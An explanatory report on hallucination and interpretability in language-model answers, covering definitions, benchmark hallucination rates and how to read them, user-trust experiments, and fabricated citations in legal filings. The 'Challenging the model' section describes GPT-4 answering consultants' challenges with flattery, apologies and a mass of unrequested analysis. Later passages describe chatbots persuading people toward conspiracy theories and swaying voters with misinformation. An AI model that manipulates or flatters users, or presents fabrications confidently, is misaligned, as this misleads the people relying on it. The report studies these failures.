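# Hallucination and interpretability in language model answers, and what prompting can do about them

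## What makes a language model's answer a hallucination, and what makes it interpretable?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Two weaknesses limit how far a reader can rely on the answers. The first is hallucination, which is when a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, as models sometimes do, with no sign of doubt. The second is poor interpretability. An answer is interpretable to the extent that a reader can see from the output why the model gave it and what it is based on, and many answers contain almost no information about either.

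*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports how three chatbots answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. GPT-5 offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. The correct answer appears to be "Production Guild of Great Britain", which a diagram by Kalai and colleagues places next to "I don't know" and an invented expansion. A model that had never encountered the guild could still have replied well by admitting ignorance or asking where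 the user had seen the abbreviation. Three replies to one question illustrate the problem but do not measure how often chatbots fail.

### How a model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single steps:

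p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and so on, and the vertical bar means "given".

The prompt is the text that the model starts from. It contains the user's question, any documents the user supplies, and often a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Everything else the model draws on is in its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. A prompting method changes the prompt but not the parameters.

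Suppose a reply so far reads "PGGB stands for". Many words beginning with P could plausibly come next. If the program happens to pick "Perfect", it calculates the next word based on the text including "Perfect", favouring words that begin with G, and continues this way to the end of the phrase. No step compares the phrase with a list of real organisations.

Training explains why the result reads so well. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers adjust the parameters so that the model assigns high probability to text that people have written. Kalai and colleagues point out that spelling, grammar and polite phrasing follow patterns that recur throughout such text, so a model learns them reliably. A private person's birthday follows no pattern and may occur in the training text once or never. Expanded abbreviations have a recurring form, a few capitalised words with matching initials,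 but the meaning of PGGB is much more like a birthday. A model can therefore produce the right form with the wrong content, although in Claude's answer even the form was wrong, since the fund's initials do not spell PGGB. Later stages of training reduce such errors but do not eliminate them.

Fluency also makes the errors harder to notice. Alansari and Luqman (2025) observe in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older language models often wrote obvious nonsense, and readers spotted their mistakes easily. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already identified fluency as the reason for concern, because text that appears fluent can mislead the people who use it.

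### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. Researchers in machine translation used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then used it for any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements about the world in general.

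These uses can conflict. In an example from the same paper, a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who studies general question answering would call it true. Liu and colleagues propose that every test of hallucination should state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For the PGGB question, the standard is the real world, and the model has no document to consult.

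When the user supplies a document, an answer can fail in two ways. It can contradict the document, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. For example, a summary might report that a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations when the document reports that it missed them. An answer can also add something the document doesn't support, which is called an extrinsic hallucination. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", a detail absent from the reference text. The date may well be right, but a reader who trusts the answer to reflect the source won't find it there.

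*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" in a second sense, for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even after the 2024 Paris games, because the answer matches its training data. The distinction helps developers tell whether a model learned its training data badly or is just out of date, but it is of little use to readers, who cannot inspect that data and receive a false statement as fact in either case. For that reason, the broader definition at the start of this section counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination.

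Many authors also require the error to be confident. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that a looser test, such as whether the text sounds plausible, would exclude almost nothing, because nearly everything a current model writes sounds plausible. They also argue that confident errors are more dangerous, because nothing in them prompts the reader to check. If DeepSeek had replied that PGGB might mean "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and that it was not sure, the suggestion would still have been wrong, but the user would have known to look it up.

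Researchers often don't follow this principle. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with the audit. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers in which the model expressed doubt, and two such rates may not measure the same thing.

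### Other names for the same errors

In psychology, a hallucination is a false perception. A language model answering a question about an abbreviation perceives nothing, so several authors have proposed other terms.

"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means filling gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on the use of language models in infectious-disease medicine, suggests that this term will help clinicians recognise the models' errors. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) use the choice between the two words to argue that a more precise metaphor helps people understand the technology better. The PGGB replies resemble what *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes as provoked confabulation, in which a person answers a question without knowing the answer, although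 *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) calls the resemblance to the clinical conditions superficial.

Researchers also define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, reserves it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. In its example, a model given identical instructions names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite case, a confident error that no rewording of the question corrects. They use "semantic illusion" for the kind that rewording can correct.

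"Fabrication" avoids the medical comparison, and about 40% of the researchers in one study that Kim and colleagues cite preferred it. The term fits an invented fund or guild better than a misread revenue figure, and to some people it implies intent.

Calling an answer "bullshit" is a different claim. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and apply it to text produced without any concern for truth. Bullshit need not be false, as the passage from Frankfurt on the linguistics blog Language Log makes clear, so a correct expansion of PGGB would also qualify if it were produced with the same lack of concern for truth. The word is therefore useful as a general warning about chatbots but not for counting errors. A reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent.

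### What makes an answer interpretable

In AI research, "interpretability" more often means the study of how the calculations inside a model produce its output. That work requires access to the model's internals and considerable expertise. A person reading a chatbot's reply has only the text, and can ask three questions about it.

A claim is verifiable if a reader can check it against a source with reasonable effort. None of the PGGB replies named a source. Claude's answer was still fairly easy to check, because a stock exchange publishes what trades on it. Readers had no similar way to check "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

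A reader needs an indication of how likely a particular answer is to be correct. GPT-5's reply included a caution that PGGB can mean different things in different contexts, but that is true of abbreviations in general, and the reply went on to present an invented phrase as a common meaning.

A model can write out the steps that lead to an answer, or explain the answer afterwards. Such an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. But the explanation is also generated text, so it can be fluent and still be wrong.

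Grounded answers and faithful explanations are easy to confuse, partly because many papers call both "faithful". An answer is grounded if the document it relies on or cites supports it. Suppose a user pastes in a list of film-industry bodies, and the model answers "Production Guild of Great Britain" and quotes the matching line, which anyone can check against the list. If the model adds that it found the name by comparing the initials of each entry, the list can't be used to check whether that explanation is faithful. The model may have recalled the name from training and added the quotation afterwards. Alansari and Luqman make a similar distinction when they divide methods of explaining hallucinations into those based on grounding and those derived from the model. A grounded answer can also be false. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics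 on Mars, and an answer that agreed with it would be grounded.

Hallucination and poor interpretability are also separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the other. A bare reply of "Production Guild of Great Britain" would contain no hallucination, but it would look just like the three false replies, and a reader would have no more reason to believe it. A model might instead reason that GB usually means Great Britain, that G before it often means Guild, and that PGGB is therefore the "Postcard Guild of Great Britain", a body invented for this example. Every step is easy to follow, but the conclusion is false, and a convincing explanation can make a hallucination harder to catch.

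Prompting methods fall roughly under the reader's three questions. Some aim to show what an answer rests on by supplying documents and requiring the model to cite them. Others aim to show how sure the model is by permitting the reply "I don't know", asking for a stated confidence, or explaining how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A third group aims to show how the model reached its answer by asking for step-by-step reasoning, or for a draft followed by a check of its claims. Several of these methods also aim to reduce errors directly. Alansari and Luqman survey them alongside methods that retrain the model, and conclude that no single approach removes hallucination completely and that combinations are the most promising.

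## How often do current models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates range from below 1% to 94%. Models differ, but much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. When a model summarises a text in the prompt, the facts it needs are in that text, and its hallucination rate may be only a few per cent. Closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, are harder. Rates also depend on whether the model can search the web. On HalluHard, a test built from realistic conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

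Testers also choose which questions to ask. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included. Models probably hallucinate more often on such questions than on the ones people ordinarily ask a chatbot.

Even with the models and questions fixed, the measured hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test in which researchers gave 57 models 200 invented species names. The best models wrote moderate or extensive accounts for at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest did so for about 65%. When the researchers also counted replies that claimed only limited knowledge, the range became roughly 0.5% to 92%.

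The biggest source of confusion is the denominator, the number a tester divides by. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10, meaning it declines to answer. The 10 wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 11% of the 90 it answers (its false-answer rate), and 50% of the 20 it does not answer correctly. A tester could publish any of these as a hallucination rate.

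### How AA-Omniscience works

Many of the figures cited for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer without search or other tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, the social sciences, science, mathematics and engineering, including software engineering. An AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

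A second language model compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the current grader. There is no separate grade for a wrong answer that comes with a warning, so the results may include errors that the previous section's definition of hallucination excludes.

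Artificial Analysis calculates three numbers from the grades:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Abstentions don't affect the score. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly.

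GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows how easily people can misread this rate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*, Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 57%, the best of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore failed to answer 43 correctly:

wrong answers: 0.86 × 43 ≈ 37

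abstentions and partial answers: 43 − 37 = 6

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions. If the 6% of replies that were neither correct nor wrong were all abstentions, it answered 94% of the questions (its coverage), and 39% of those answers were wrong (37 of 94). These are poor results on hard questions, but the share of answers that were false is far below 86%.

A hypothetical model with the same accuracy as GPT-5.5 but a hallucination rate of 36%, which Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Opus 4.7, would give about 15 wrong answers and decline to answer 28 questions. That is fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5 gives.

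The table repeats the calculation for three more models, using results from The Decoder and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The last three columns are calculated from rounded figures, with partial answers counted as abstentions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Abstentions per 100 questions | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
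| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 | 6 | 39% |
| Hypothetical model | 57% | 36% | 15 | 28 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22 | 23 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 | 18 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 8 | 42 | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, 43 and 42, but Astra gives more right answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may suit a quiz. For someone checking a drug dose, a false answer can do far more harm than an abstention, so Argon would be the better choice.

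A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Journalists sometimes misreport what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions it was asked. The same figure appears in The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, but there it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions Grok did not get right, so the share of all questions it answered wrongly must be smaller.

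### The latest results

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gave these leaders at the start of November 2026:

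| Measure | Highest-placed models |
|---|---|
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Command A+ 14% |
| Highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 68% |
| Highest net score | Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48, Claude Fable 5.1 46 |

Voss gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis's page lists the 4% figure for Argon, a different Google model. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) likewise calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Carbon led on net score rather than hallucination rate.

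Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the list but far from the most cautious. Its accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, and therefore had a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate and net score imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can be no higher than about 48%. On nearly all the questions it didn't answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partial answer.

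Argon's 4% therefore amounts to about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. With so few errors, mistakes in the reference answers matter. When OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, that person disagreed with the agreed answer 5.6% of the time, and OpenAI attributed half of these disagreements to grading errors or the third person's own mistakes. If even 1% or 2% of the reference answers in AA-Omniscience were wrong, they could account for much of Argon's recorded errors. Argon's rate on the older version of AA-Omniscience was 15%, so changing the questions can change the rate considerably.

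Leaked questions are less of a worry. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions, which developers could have trained their models on, and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private sets were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average.

The ranking of the top models may already have changed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index, of which AA-Omniscience is only one part.

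### Longer answers and summaries

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time, but people often ask for a paragraph or a page, and such an answer can be partly right. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models on these longer answers. Its program randomly picks an entity, such as a person, business or painting, from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. It then prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children.

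The program gives one point for an abstention. If the reply attempts an answer, the program compares it with the entity's Wikipedia description. A reply that does not resemble the description earns nothing, since the model has apparently described something else. A reply that passes earns one point for each of the three facts it states correctly. Robertson and colleagues separately report gaps in the breadth of a model's knowledge (it cannot identify the entity) and in its depth (it can identify the entity but not give the details correctly). They also adjust accuracy for difficulty, because a famous actor is more likely than an obscure painting to appear in a model's training data.

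The test counts a fact that the reply leaves out as incorrect, just like a false one, so a high error count may partly reflect omissions. The automatic checks are also imperfect, so small differences between models on this test mean little. The comparison with the description agreed with human judges 79% of the time, and the check of individual facts agreed 88% of the time.

Rates for summaries are much lower. Vectara, a company that sells search software, gives models a text to summarise and uses another model to find summaries containing claims that the text does not support. Voss gives Vectara's July 2026 rates as 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for an unspecified Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given Voss's errors over AA-Omniscience, these figures are best treated as rough. Unlike a closed-book test, Vectara's test checks a summary only against its source, so a summary can pass while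 repeating an error in the source.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 compares it with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian-language news site bb.lv, reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often, but factual errors in its answers fell by only 3%. The two figures may differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, which leaves more room for error.

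Both percentages describe a change from an unstated starting point, so neither is a hallucination rate. OpenAI cautions that the conversations do not represent ordinary ChatGPT use. The selection may also favour GPT-5.5. If the flagged errors came from earlier models, GPT-5.5 was tested on questions that those models had already got wrong.

For autumn 2026, Google's model card and safety report on Gemini 4 Argon are consistent with the independent test. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises them as showing fewer hallucinations, but complains that Google switches between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison so that Argon always comes out ahead. Artificial Analysis's figures are more useful for comparing companies because it asks every model the same questions.

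### Do models know more, or abstain more?

Models answer more factual questions correctly than they did a year ago, but how often they abstain rather than guess has changed unevenly. The original AA-Omniscience questions allow a comparison from November 2025 to September 2026, although Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading in August, which raised scores slightly.

At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each had an accuracy of 39%, and only three of the models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis recorded GPT-5.5 in the lead with 57% by April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% by September.

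OpenAI's models first reduced wrong answers by getting more questions right, and later mostly by abstaining more often. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 gave 37, and the improvement came entirely from getting more questions right, because its hallucination rate was slightly higher. GPT-6 Astra gave 19. At GPT-5.5's hallucination rate, it would have given about 32, so most of the second improvement came from abstaining more often.

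Between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Argon, accuracy fell by 5 points, while wrong answers dropped from about 22 to 8 per 100 questions. The newer model was more cautious, so some of the lost accuracy may come from withheld guesses that would have been right.

Anthropic's recent models seem to have become less cautious. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) gives a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5 in June. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score in September imply a rate of about 73%, although the two rates may come from different model settings. The same post gives 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both Chinese models.

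## How do false and uncheckable answers affect users' trust?

Users who trust a chatbot expect its answers to be right and are willing to depend on them. This attitude differs from reliance, which is behaviour, such as copying an answer into a report. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but a lawyer who doesn't trust chatbots may still paste in a citation when a deadline is close, and a colleague who does may look up every citation out of habit. Researchers typically measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by how often people's final answers match the model's.

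Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 20 errors, while a user who rejects every answer loses 80 correct ones. To accept only the correct answers, the user must be able to tell them from the wrong ones, and more trust would not help with that. Researchers therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which rises and falls with the accuracy of the answers.

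### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's explanation of its answer to each question, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

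The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigns to the letter it picks, relative to the other letters. They compared it with people's estimates using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

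The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, which was only about half the time. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and people used to better performance would expect more. The difficulty of the questions does not explain the low AUC as easily, because the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the same questions.

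A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer text made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at spotting errors (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements).

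Wording had a more useful effect, because people thought an answer was less likely to be right when its explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and a warning is of limited use to someone who can't look up the answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

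### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how people respond when they can check a model's answers. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them replies from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

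| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. This probably reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and wrong answers to such questions tend to look plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but sources raised agreement with right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

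Which format serves users best depends on how often the model is right. If *a* is the share of right answers from the model, *R* the rate at which people agree with right answers, and *W* the rate at which they agree with wrong ones, then:

user's accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Theta was right 50% of the time, and users who saw only sources were right 53% of the time, slightly more than the 52% for users who saw both an explanation and sources. The two formats would give users equal accuracy if the model were right about 57% of the time, and above that the combination would be better. If the model were right 90% of the time, users who saw both would reach about 74%, well below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. Underreliance would therefore lose users more accuracy as models improve. These projections assume that people would agree with a better model at the same rates,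 which the experiment did not test.

By chance, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. Some of that difference may be due to the three questions themselves.

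### Expressions of doubt

People respond strongly to how sure an answer sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". Even the neutral "I would answer it's" reached 68%. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 responses, so small differences between phrases mean little.

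Microsoft suggests that AI products use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce overreliance, and advises designers to test the effect because such measures can backfire. In the experiment Microsoft cites, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they wanted. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong, and a fourth group saw no AI answers.

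| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| Doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal doubt ("It's unclear, but…") | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person wording differed significantly from answers that expressed no doubt. People without the AI arrived at its answer 58% of the time.

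The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so an answer with a warning was no more likely to be wrong than one without. People's accuracy still rose, probably because the warnings led them to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a warning and 23% of those without. Warnings that matched the model's real errors might raise accuracy more, depending on how reliable the model's stated confidence is, which a later section covers.

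### Challenging the model

A user who doubts an answer can also ask the model to justify it. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick analysed the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, 4,339 prompts in all.

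When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of arguments and claims to credibility. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

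Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. If 72 of them tried to validate the output, most did not challenge the model.

The study has clear limits. Downes points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business task had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation would not necessarily be a fault. A list of tactics also cannot show how many consultants would have changed their minds after a plainer reply. Kim and colleagues cite many studies that found the opposite behaviour, with models changing their answers when users challenged them. A challenged model may therefore defend an error more strongly or drop a correct answer, so challenging it is no substitute for checking an outside source.

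Experiments on deliberate persuasion suggest that people find it hard to judge a conversation with a language model while they are having it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it.

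Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive political chatbots supplied the most information and also the most misinformation. David Rand, one of the researchers, explains that a chatbot that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The researchers asked these chatbots to persuade, whereas most hallucinations arise without that instruction, but the volume of information may matter in both cases.

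### Invented citations in courts and consultancy reports

In 2023, lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations, and a few in which AI use was only alleged.

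eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counted 149 cases in the database in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave 1,545 on 4 June 2026. The latest count comes from Vaquill, a vendor that examined the database in October 2026 and found 2,184 cases as of 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

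These counts work out to about three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since. The increase seems to have levelled off during 2026, although the figures also depend on when courts issue decisions and when Charlotin learns of them. The database omits fake citations that nobody caught, so the true number is higher. It also cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

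Penalties have often been small by the standards of litigation. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, Burton's personal data project covering 342 American cases, puts the highest penalty in the United States up to October 2025 at $31,100. It was imposed in a case that involved both invented citations and false quotations.

Lawyers can't avoid hallucinations just by switching to specialist software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

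Consultants have made the same mistake. The Australian government paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) for a report on its welfare system, which it published in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, drew attention to the errors. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system.

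According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte wrote in the new version that the corrections did not affect the report's substance, findings or recommendations. If so, the removed references did not support the findings, and readers of the original had no way to tell what did. Fortune also reported that a second Deloitte report, for a government client in Canada, allegedly cited invented research.

### The cost of checking

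An answer saves time only if checking it takes less time than finding the information another way. Suppose finding one citation by hand takes *T* minutes, checking one from a model takes *c* minutes, and the model is right with probability *p*. A careful user checks every citation and replaces the wrong ones by hand, so the average time saved on each is:

T − [c + (1 − p) × T] = pT − c

Suppose a lawyer needs 20 citations and would take 10 minutes to find each one, or 200 minutes in all. A model supplies 20, of which 18 are correct. If each check takes 3 minutes, checking all 20 takes 60 minutes and replacing the two bad ones takes 20, so the lawyer saves two hours. If each check takes 9 minutes, the total is again 200 minutes and the lawyer saves no time, even though 90% of the model's citations were correct.

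The lawyer has to check all 20 citations because the two wrong ones look like the rest. If each citation independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%.

Some answers take much longer to check than others. A lawyer can usually find out in a minute or two whether a case exists by searching a legal database, but has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point at issue. A claim with no source may take as long to check as it would to research from scratch, so an answer that a reader cannot easily verify can be useless even when it is true. Participants in the Theta experiment described this problem, and one wrote that with no way to verify the information, "my gut was my best answer".

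Kim and colleagues found that people spent 2.1 minutes on questions where they opened at least one source, compared with 1.1 minutes where they opened none. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference in accuracy may be due to who clicked. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source.

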